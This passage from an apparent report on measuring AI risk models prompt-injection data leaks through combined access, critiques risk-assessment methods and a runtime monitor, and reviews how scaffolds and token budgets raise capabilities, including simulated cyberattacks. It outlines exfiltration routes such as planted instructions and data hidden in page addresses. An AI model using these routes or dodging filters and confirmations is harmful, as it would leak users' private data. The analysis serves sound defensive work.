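| Both | 1 |
| Both, with human confirmation | 0.1 |

The effects of the two kinds of access interact here. Access to private data adds no leaks by itself, and neither does the ability to send messages, so adding their separate effects predicts zero, but together they produce one leak a year. A company that assessed each tool separately, starting from an assistant with neither, could approve both on sound evidence and still end up with the leak. As with the plug-in and its instructions, the effect depends on the combination, so "the risk of the email tool" has no definite value until someone specifies what else the system can access.

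Safeguards also interact. Improving the filter so that it misses 10% of attempts instead of 20% would prevent 0.5 leaks a year if there is no human confirmation, but only 0.05 if there is. On an assistant with no private data, the better filter would prevent no leaks.

If the tasks are independent, an expected value of one leak a year means about a 63% chance of at least one leak in any given year. Human confirmation lowers that chance to just under 10%.

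The formula requires the filter's miss rate for attempts that have already fooled the assistant. An attacker who can write instructions that the assistant follows may also be good at disguising the outgoing message. The filter might miss 20% of attempts in a general test but 60% of those that fooled the assistant, which would mean three leaks a year. Human confirmation has a similar weakness, because someone who approves forty harmless messages a day may stop reading them. A tool that produces more messages could therefore make the check on each one less effective.

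The estimate of zero leaks for an assistant that can't send messages also assumes that nobody gives it that ability later. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a member of staff links the assistant to a mail account at the start of the year. The expected number of leaks is then 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, even though the assistant can't send anything today. An analyst can likewise estimate the harm under every access set the system might obtain and weight it by the probability that the system obtains that set. This accounts for reachable capabilities, which an estimate based only on present access leaves out.

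### Why incident records mislead

Comparing incident rates at workplaces with different access spares the analyst from estimating any steps, but it can get the direction of the effect wrong. Imagine 2,000 workplaces that use the same assistant. At low-hazard sites, 1% have an incident each year with narrow access and 2% with broad access. At high-hazard sites, such as hospitals, the figures are 10% and 20%. Managers have been careful to give broad access mostly at the low-hazard sites.

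| Sites | Broad access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Low-hazard | 18 incidents at 900 sites (2%) | 1 incident at 100 sites (1%) |
| High-hazard | 20 incidents at 100 sites (20%) | 90 incidents at 900 sites (10%) |
| All | 38 incidents at 1,000 sites (3.8%) | 91 incidents at 1,000 sites (9.1%) |

Broad access doubles the risk at both kinds of site, yet the sites with broad access have fewer than half as many incidents overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Giving every site broad access would raise the number of incidents from 129 a year to 220. A regulator who saw only the bottom row might encourage it, expecting a rate of 3.8%, or 76 incidents a year.

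The regulator's mistake is to treat observing access as if it were the same as setting it. Learning that a site has broad access is evidence about the site, because managers chose where to allow it. Giving a site broad access changes the access and leaves the hazard as it was. In the notation of causal inference, "do" marks a variable that somebody has set:

- P(incident | broad) = 3.8%, and P(incident | narrow) = 9.1%;
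- P(incident | do(broad)) = 11%, and P(incident | do(narrow)) = 5.5%.

To get the second pair, the analyst calculates the rate for each kind of site and weights it by that kind's share of all 2,000 sites. Half the sites are low-hazard and half are high-hazard, so the rate under broad access is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

This correction works only if somebody has recorded the hazard at each site and no unrecorded difference affects both access and incidents. The analyst also has to avoid adjusting for things that access changes. For example, if broad access causes harm by letting the assistant open more files, comparing only sites where it opened the same number of files would hide part of the harm.

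Real incident records are worse than the ones in this example, because they rarely include the sites where nothing happened. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) lists what a credible study of automation and harm would need, and most of it also applies to access. Researchers would need to know how many systems were in use to turn incident counts into rates. They would also need experts to code how automated each system was when it failed, which most AI incident databases don't record. Even then, publicly known incidents are a biased sample, because databases are more likely to include those that attract attention.

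Srivastava and Sah estimate that a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference in harm would require more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation. The doubling in the example above would be harder to detect. They also suggest looking for cases where something other than a manager's judgement determines the level of automation. For instance, if a law requires human review above a certain transaction value, researchers could compare transactions just below the limit with those just above it. They leave these studies to future work.

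A company is better placed than an outside researcher because it controls the access. It could give a new tool to a randomly chosen half of its sites and compare the results. Random assignment would spread the hazards evenly between the groups. If harms are rare, though, even a large trial might record only a few incidents.

Testing the steps separately is faster than waiting for real leaks, since 50 leaks would take 50 years in the example office. If testers plant 1,000 hostile documents and the assistant follows the instructions in 50, they can be fairly confident that the true rate is between about 3.5% and 6.5%. The planted documents must resemble the ones attackers would write. For ordinary operation, Srivastava and Sah recommend logging near misses, failures that somebody catches before they take effect, as aviation does through confidential reporting.

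An experiment can also isolate a single pathway. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) does this for discrimination in lending. Under its scheme, a bank publishes a causal graph before using a model and labels each path from a protected attribute, such as gender, as permitted or forbidden. The auditor then changes the attribute in a simulation, lets the effect travel only along the forbidden paths, and counts how many decisions change.

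Kareem and Çeliktaş tested this on 10,000 synthetic loan applicants. When gender affected decisions only through debt and credit scores, which the graph permitted, the measured harm was zero, although approval rates for men and women still differed by 6.6 percentage points. When they added direct discrimination, forbidden paths changed 43% of decisions. The gap in approval rates was then 29 percentage points, but no one could have told from that figure alone which path had caused it.

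The same idea could work for access. Testers could delete the hostile text from a document, keep the user's request unchanged, and count how many outgoing messages change. This would separate messages the assistant sent because a user wanted them from those it sent because an attacker did. Comparing the total number of outgoing messages before and after the company added the email tool would mix the two.

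### Published methods

Several groups have turned parts of this reasoning into general methods, which differ in how many pathways they cover and where their numbers come from.

Srivastava and Sah use a single pathway, in which the expected loss per decision is the probability that the system fails, times the probability that a failure leads to harm at the given level of automation, times the average loss when harm occurs. They score automation from 0 to 1, as the highest of three scores: how much the system decides alone, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people notice a failure. Automation in this sense is closer to permissions than to affordances.

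In the paper's invented credit example, a lender's system handles 1,000 applications a month and fails on 3% of them. Each failure that takes effect costs $50,000. With high automation, 85% of failures take effect, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% take effect, and the expected loss falls to $225,000. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the lender is $950,000 a month better off with human review.

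In this calculation, Srivastava and Sah assume that automation doesn't change how often the system fails. They acknowledge that this may be false, for example if highly automated systems get more testing or meet more unusual cases. The assumption is usually wrong for changes of access, because a tool that lets in documents from strangers makes new failures possible. Srivastava and Sah also assume that harm requires a failure, so their formula doesn't cover a stolen model that writes working attack code for a thief, since that model has not failed.

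Their one real case shows how little a single event reveals about the probability of failure. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed software with a configuration error and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah estimate that the firm could have lost at most $500 million, set the probability that a failure causes harm at 0.9, and calculate that the probability of failure was 0.98. But this treats the actual loss as the loss to be expected beforehand. Even if the software had only a 10% chance of failing, the firm would have lost the same amount on the day it failed.

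Their paper concludes that Knight Capital should have spent more of its budget on oversight and less on making the software accurate, but its figures don't show this. In the paper's alternative scenarios, stronger oversight reduces the expected loss to about $74 million and better testing reduces it to $45 million. The better investment depends on what each would have cost, and the paper gives a rough cost only for oversight.

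When the harm comes from attackers, an analyst also needs to know what would happen without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with this baseline, built on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. It then estimates how AI changes each factor in an attack, using scores on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators. A Bayesian network (a causal diagram with probabilities attached) combines the factors, and repeated sampling from it produces a range of results. The output is the proportional increase in expected harm from AI and each factor's share of it.

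A baseline matters for ordinary access too. If the office assistant replaces clerks who would have leaked data 0.4 times a year, its one expected leak a year is a net increase of 0.6.

A test score doesn't measure the probability of harm, so someone has to estimate that probability from the score. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) proposes that experts do this. Any such estimate would have to account for the tools the model had during the test, to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

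*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) aims to cover as many pathways as possible, which means analysing each one less deeply. Engineers in aerospace and nuclear power have long used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of rare disasters from the chances of the events leading to them. In the adapted version, assessors examine a system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its affordances, and the areas of life it could affect. (Affordances here include a system's configuration, which Sharkey and colleagues would count as part of the system.) Assessors build pathways forwards from these features and backwards from possible harms, then assign each scenario a likelihood band and one of six severity levels.

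One of their techniques is to take each feature in turn and consider what could happen if it reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. This would reveal no leak in an office assistant that has neither private data nor email, because leaking the data by email requires both. A second technique is to examine features in pairs and look for pathways that neither opens alone, and this would reveal the leak.

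Even checking every pair may not be enough. The leak requires three kinds of access, because the assistant must also read documents from outside. A system with 20 tools has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues suggest using known cases and brainstorming to consider larger combinations, instead of checking them all. This method can find the leak because it is well known, but it might miss a new combination.

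The methods so far produce an estimate at one point in time. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a program that updates its estimate continuously as it monitors a system's inputs and actions. The program predicts what the system will do next, measures how far the actual behaviour differs, and infers whether the likely source of risk is the system's data, hardware or model. It can then restrict that component.

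In their example, again with invented numbers, a medical assistant that usually gives cautious answers about combining two drugs says confidently that no special review is needed. The monitor had given such an answer a 4% probability. It rates the risk from data at 0.977, above the limit of 0.3, so it disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree.

These ratings don't estimate H. The 0.977 is the probability that a hidden variable is above zero, and Banerjee and Raju don't have the evidence needed to connect it to actual harm. The three components also don't include external tools, though Banerjee and Raju say more components could be added. If a company gave the assistant an email account, the monitor might detect the change in behaviour but would have to attribute the added risk to data, hardware or the model. An attack that produced ordinary-looking messages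 might cause little surprise.

Banerjee and Raju prove several guarantees, but only under assumptions that would need to be verified for each system. One theorem bounds the chance that any of the three risks exceeds its limit over a period. To be 95% sure that none does over ten time steps, the monitor can divide the permitted 5% equally among the 30 combinations of risk and time step, which allows about 0.17% for each. The predicted probabilities must stay below this by a margin that covers their possible error, which is very hard to measure for rare harms.

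| Method | Inputs | Output | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and Sah | Failure rate, level of automation, average loss | Expected loss per decision | None yet; an invented example and one past event |
| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | Attack scenarios, a baseline without AI, test scores, estimates by people and language models | Proportional increase in expected harm, with uncertainty | Compares human estimates with those of language models |
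| Wisakanto and colleagues | Features of the system, test results, expert judgement | Report card of risk levels, with a log of the reasoning | An early version of the workbook was in initial user testing in 2025 |
| Banerjee and Raju | The system's inputs and actions over time | Risk ratings for data, hardware and model; a corrective action | No experiments; proofs under stated assumptions |
| Kareem and Çeliktaş | A causal graph with permitted and forbidden paths; a trained classifier and its data | Share of decisions that forbidden paths change | Synthetic applicants and one public credit dataset |

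None of these results shows that a method can predict how much harm a new tool will cause. Kareem and Çeliktaş come closest to a real test, because they put known discrimination into their data and could check whether the method found it. But they measured fairness in a yes-or-no decision, where the auditor can rerun every case. An agent with a browser acts over many steps in an environment the auditor doesn't control.

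### Invented probabilities, missing pathways and false precision

One objection is that many of the probabilities are guesses, and multiplying guesses doesn't produce evidence. Wisakanto and colleagues reply that existing assessments already depend on assumptions, often unstated. Their method requires assessors to record the assumptions, the evidence and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. When team members disagree, they examine one another's reasoning and revise their estimates, a procedure adapted from the Delphi technique for consulting experts.

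This reply is partly right. A critic can dispute "the assistant follows 5% of hostile instructions", and a tester can replace the guess with a measurement, whereas "the risk is acceptable" is harder to dispute or measure. But agreement among assessors is weak evidence that they are right, because they may have read the same papers and share the same mistakes. The modellers are not entirely independent either. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) thanks Wisakanto and her co-author Richard Mallah among its advisers and reviewers, though it notes that their advice does not imply endorsement.

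The revision procedure also favours the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid understating risk. That makes sense for deciding whether a system needs attention, but it is less suitable for measuring a tool's effect. Assessors might be more cautious about the new access than the old, and part of the difference between the estimates would then come from their caution.

Missing pathways are a more serious problem, because more accurate estimates for the listed pathways don't correct for them. Kareem and Çeliktaş tested their method with correct and incorrect causal graphs. With the correct graph, it found that direct discrimination changed 43% of decisions. When they left out the arrow for direct discrimination, the figure fell to 1.2% (confidence interval 0.8% to 1.8%), although the discrimination was still in the data. The interval was narrow because it covered only sampling error, so an auditor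 who relied on it would have confidently passed the system.

Adding an arrow that didn't belong made much less difference, raising the figure from 43% to 44.5%. This is one experiment with synthetic data, but it suggests that analysts should include doubtful pathways and rule them out by testing. In the office example, the zero for an assistant without email is correct only if data can't get out another way. If the assistant can open web pages, it might put private data into the address of a page it requests, and an attacker who owns the page could read it. The analyst should include this pathway even if nobody has seen the assistant use it.

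Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no list can be complete. Working both forwards and backwards should catch some omissions, and they recommend leaving a margin for risks that nobody has thought of. They don't show how large the margin should be, and it is hard to see how anyone could. A capable AI system may also find pathways of its own, a difficulty that nuclear engineers don't have. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

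False precision is easier to deal with. Suppose each of the three percentages in the leak example could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all three are double their true values, the true figure is an eighth of a leak a year, and if all three are half their true values, it is eight. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a reasonable range is about 0.3 to 3.3 leaks a year. Reporting "1.0 leaks" would hide that uncertainty.

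For this reason, Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. But a band can hide the effect of a change in access. If one band runs from 1% to 10%, a tool that doubles the risk from 2% to 4% leaves the system in the same band. Bands are useful for finding the scenarios that matter most, but an assessor who wants to know how a tool changes the risk should also estimate the ratio of the risk with the tool to the risk without it.

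The ratio of the two risk estimates is often more reliable than either estimate. It may be unclear whether the office should expect 0.3 leaks a year or 3.3, but human confirmation that stops 90% of leaks reduces the number by a factor of ten either way. The uncertain percentages appear in both estimates, so they cancel in the ratio unless the new access changes them. This would happen, for example, if the assistant started reading mail from strangers and the share of hostile documents rose.

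How much precision an analyst needs depends on the decision. If the company will accept up to half a leak a year, the range without confirmation runs from below that limit to well above it, so better measurements could change the decision. With confirmation, the range is about 0.03 to 0.33 leaks a year, all below the limit. The company could then approve the email account without knowing the other percentages more exactly, provided it has checked that the people confirming messages stop nine in ten bad ones.

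## How tools, scaffolding and computing power change what a model can do

In the office example, the assistant's abilities were fixed, and the only question was how often they would lead to a leak. But tools, the software around the model and more computing power can also change what an assistant can do. Evaluators can measure these effects by keeping the model's weights the same and varying everything else.

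### How a tool call works

A language model produces text and nothing else, so other software has to open the web pages and send the emails. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI, gives the example of a user who asks what to pack for a trip. If the model can call a weather service, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The software sends the model the question and a list of tools, with each tool's purpose and the information it needs.
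2. The model writes a request in an agreed format, naming the weather service, the city and the dates.
3. The software recognises the request, checks that the system has permission to make it, and contacts the weather service.
4. The software adds the forecast to the conversation and runs the model again on the longer text.
5. The model writes its advice or requests another tool.

Nothing happens outside the conversation until the software contacts the service, so a permission check has to come before that.

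The forecast helps because it is newer than the model's training data, and a calculator helps because it is exact, as with the six-digit sums.

Tools also let a model check its work. In a chat window, a model can write a program but can't run it to test whether it works. With a code interpreter, it can run the program, read any error message and try again. If 30% of first drafts work and each round of correction fixes half of the remaining failures, 65% of programs work after one round and 82.5% after two, even though the model is no better at writing first drafts.

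A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and ordinary use doesn't change its weights, so it can lose earlier work during a long task. If it can save notes to a file, it can return to that work days later. Other tools let the system act. For example, an email account may not improve an assistant's answers, but it lets them take effect without a person passing them on.

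### Scaffolding and computing power

The program that repeats these steps is the core of a scaffold, which many researchers call a harness. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes several designs. In the simplest, ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, a more elaborate design, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the action with the highest rating.

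A scaffold also controls what the model sees. In a 2026 analysis, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues count prompts, written guidance for particular tasks, calls to other models, and the handling of memory and long histories as parts of a scaffold. Like a plug-in, a scaffold can therefore change both the system and its affordances.

More computing power lets a system work on a task for longer. Evaluators usually measure this work in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes, and limit how many the system may use for each task. A system can spend its tokens on one long attempt, in which it explores and corrects mistakes, or on several separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% chance per attempt, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success.

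This formula often overstates the benefit of retrying. Attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, so they aren't fully independent. Someone or something also has to pick out the correct answer. A test program can do that for code, but patients often can't do it for medical advice, so 20 conflicting answers aren't much more useful to them than one.

### Gains that don't come from a better base model

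*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies improvements like these into three kinds that already exist and three that may become important. Goemans and colleagues are concerned that developers who test a model before release may miss abilities that such improvements add later.

| Gain | Where it comes from | Example |
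|---|---|---|
| Inference | More computing power at the time of use | DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using more tokens |
| Systems | Tools, scaffolds, prompts, or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose | Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software vulnerability |
| Asset | Restricted data, expertise or equipment that the developer and testers lack | A government combines a model with classified data |
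| Embodiment (prospective) | Sensors and machinery | A model controls a general-purpose robot |
| Continual learning (prospective) | Learning that goes on after release | A model adapts to new situations and drifts into unsafe behaviour |
| Diffusion (prospective) | Many systems in use at once | Trading agents react to one another and a small failure spreads |

"Non-model" here means independent of advances in the base model. The term is loose, because fine-tuning and most forms of continual learning change the weights, and an auditor who defines a model by its weights would say that the model has changed. Diffusion differs in that it concerns what many systems do together, and it need not make any one of them more capable.

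The systems gain and the inference gain can also depend on each other. An agent that searches for software flaws may need both a debugger and enough tokens to examine a large amount of code, so the gain from adding either one depends on whether the agent already has the other.

Evidence is scarcest for asset gain because few people can test it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that it could be large, citing a finding that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. That finding comes from a 2023 survey whose estimates of this size are doubtful (discussed below). One such estimate came from using scientific papers, which are not really a restricted asset.

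### The same model with and without its memory

OpenAI's Astra model, released in September 2026, shows how much a scaffold can matter. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports Astra's results with two scaffolds in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals an agent must work out by playing. Agents score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

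| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
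| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores on the two harnesses, 62.7% on Standard and 99.9% on the adapter, came from runs at different levels of effort, though people usually compare them. The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. More reasoning raised scores a great deal on the Standard harness, apart from an odd result with no reasoning, but hardly changed them on the adapter. This is partly because scores near 100% leave little room for improvement. But an agent that keeps its earlier reasoning also has less to work out again at each step, which fits the lower cost of every adapter run.

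OpenAI had found the same problem with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to interpret the game from scratch every time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long enough. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older history instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with its finding.

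Harness and effort changed together in both comparisons, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. It is also easy to credit the model with gains that came from these settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. About 55 points of the 92-point gap therefore remain when both models run under the same conditions, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness and effort.

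ARC Prize also ran Astra in a sandbox where it could execute code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to navigate, then wrote others to handle combat and moving patrols. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize notes that the human players had no code interpreter, so it treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out of the sandbox.

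### When one scaffold replaces another

A reader of the Astra results might expect elaborate commercial scaffolds to beat simple ones easily. In most recent tests on coding, they didn't.

METR tested whether scaffolding changes a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. It ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex. To check whether the differences might be due to chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million barely changed its result.

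This comparison is limited because people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as it goes, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user. METR also thinks small changes to its versions of the two products could have improved them moderately.

An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added a control that most comparisons lack: they reran the same model in the same scaffold. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same scaffold altered just as many. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while Claude Code adds tools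 for searching and editing files, long instructions and automatic summaries. Yet on a larger set of 447 tasks, which four of the models attempted, the solve rates in these two scaffolds differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

The choice of scaffold did matter for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. A company that chose its scaffold based on one model's results could therefore end up with a weaker scaffold when it changed models.

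Two other studies also found that changing the scaffold did little to raise pass rates. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, and with so few tasks, most of those differences could be chance. The tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) moved four models from mini-SWE-agent to three other scaffolds on 58 chains of coding tasks. No move raised a model's first-attempt pass rate, and one lowered it by 29.3 points.

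Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard than models did, after adjusting for price and benchmark. The leaderboard records accuracy and cost for 18 models on tasks that include web research, science and programming. In some cases a specialised scaffold achieved the same accuracy as a general one at roughly a hundredth of the cost. Most specialised scaffolds improved average accuracy, though some models did worse with them.

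That last result needs caution because most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy set of tasks. Gundlach and colleagues also call the work a first pass, with data analysis by Claude Opus. But the study covers a wider range of tasks than the coding studies do, and its general scaffold may simply have been a poor fit for some of them.

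The large effects seem to come from removing something the model needs. Astra lost its reasoning between moves, and Qwen had its responses cut off. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one scaffold solved 19.1% of tasks with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Once a coding model has a command line, a working memory and enough room to finish, a more elaborate scaffold adds much less.

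### Larger token budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of computing power in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran six models on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold throughout. They gave the models far more tokens than usual, summarised long histories, and allowed repeated submissions. The models attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether an answer was correct and five without. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget beyond the top of its usual range.

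| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
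| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the mathematics figure rests on only 12 problems. Software tasks do benefit from a lot of computing power, but their gains look small because evaluators already allow millions of tokens, and most of the benefit comes before that limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, stopped rising within the usual limit of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

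Repeated submission raised scores on all five benchmarks by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it wasn't. But McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct, or scored the best submission on HealthBench. Without feedback, a model could therefore pass even after replacing a right answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

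In cybersecurity, AISI estimated the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours of expert work to 14. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so for models released over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI said its earlier tests understated what models could do because they used the 2.5 million token limit and a simple scaffold.

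When a test limits how many tokens a model can use, the longest tasks are the first to be affected. One AISI test, a simulated corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. No model that AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million might have concluded that the models lacked the skill, when they only needed more tokens.

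Adding tokens improves a model's success rate less and less as the budget grows. In cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 30% to 50% takes four doublings, or 16 times as many tokens. Reaching 70% takes another four doublings, which brings the budget to 256 times the original.

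### Compute-equivalent gain

Twelve points in mathematics and twelve in medicine aren't comparable, so it is hard to say which improvement matters more. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. To calculate it:

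1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure its performance *p\** with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute *C′* that a model would need to reach *p\** without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

In one of their examples, a second model picks the best of many answers to a mathematics problem. Training it on human judgements of each reasoning step, instead of on final answers alone, raised accuracy by about 8 points. Without that change, a model with 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher. If accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

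The published data often gave only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a 2023 model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), could use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. For WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to use a browser, the gain was more than 13-fold on a question-answering test.

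Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Developing them typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, though some made each use of the model 100 times more expensive.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and Toolformer differed from GPT-3 in more than its tools, since researchers had fine-tuned it to use them. Extrapolation can also produce absurd numbers. For one set of mathematics problems, the logarithmic rule gave a gain of 1,700 from cleaned scientific papers, and adding a vote among many answers raised it to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues say some of these estimates seem implausibly high. The gains also depend on the task. A calculator may improve arithmetic as much as 20 times the training compute would and not improve translation at all,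 while more training tends to help with both.

### Does the base model set the limit?

One objection is that none of this changes the overall risk much, because the base model limits what any scaffold or token budget can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept part of this objection. Many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They also say that standard tools and prompting methods are now so common that they "do not alter the safety calculus of the base model".

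The coding studies give the objection considerable support. Liu and Han cite a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the same scaffold. In their own tests on the 45 hardest repairs, the weakest model solved 10 to 15, depending on the scaffold, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38. AISI saw the same pattern in its 32-step simulated corporate network. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) an average of 9.8.

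But these comparisons can't show that common tools have stopped mattering, because every scaffold in them had those tools. If two agents both have a command line, the difference between their scores doesn't measure how much the command line helps. Without it, neither agent could run a test or edit a file, so a person would have to do the repair. Standard tools may no longer distinguish one product from another, but for a company deciding whether to connect a particular assistant to its files, they still determine most of what the assistant could do.

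Goemans and colleagues reply that even if the most capable systems remain at the frontier, cheaper enhancements increase what everyone else can do, so more people can reach a dangerous level of capability. In the risk formula, this increases the number of opportunities for harm, even if the worst possible harm stays the same.

AISI's results support this reply for computing power. On its simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill. Surprisingly, the findings on scaffolds support it too. If a simple loop with a command line does about as well as an elaborate product, an attacker doesn't need to be good at building scaffolds.

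Some people still can't afford the computing power needed for large gains. When each doubling of the budget adds a fixed number of points to a model's score, modest gains are cheap but reliable success on hard tasks is expensive, though falling prices will make more of these gains affordable. An attacker also needs a capable model, because giving a weaker one more tokens makes up only some of the difference. Goemans and colleagues suggest that basic additions matter less as models improve, while complex systems with many tools may matter more. The studies here mostly tested ordinary coding agents, so they don't show whether this is right.

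The objection is right about where the frontier lies, but the reply is also right that other things matter. It is much less certain how many more people could cause serious harm, because professional evaluators ran these tests, and nobody in them had to obtain a model, choose a victim or avoid arrest.

### From a benchmark score to a harm

Whether success in a test carries over to a real attack depends partly on the target. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks that someone already had access to. AISI did not conclude the same about well-defended networks, because its simulated networks lack security features that make real targets harder to attack.

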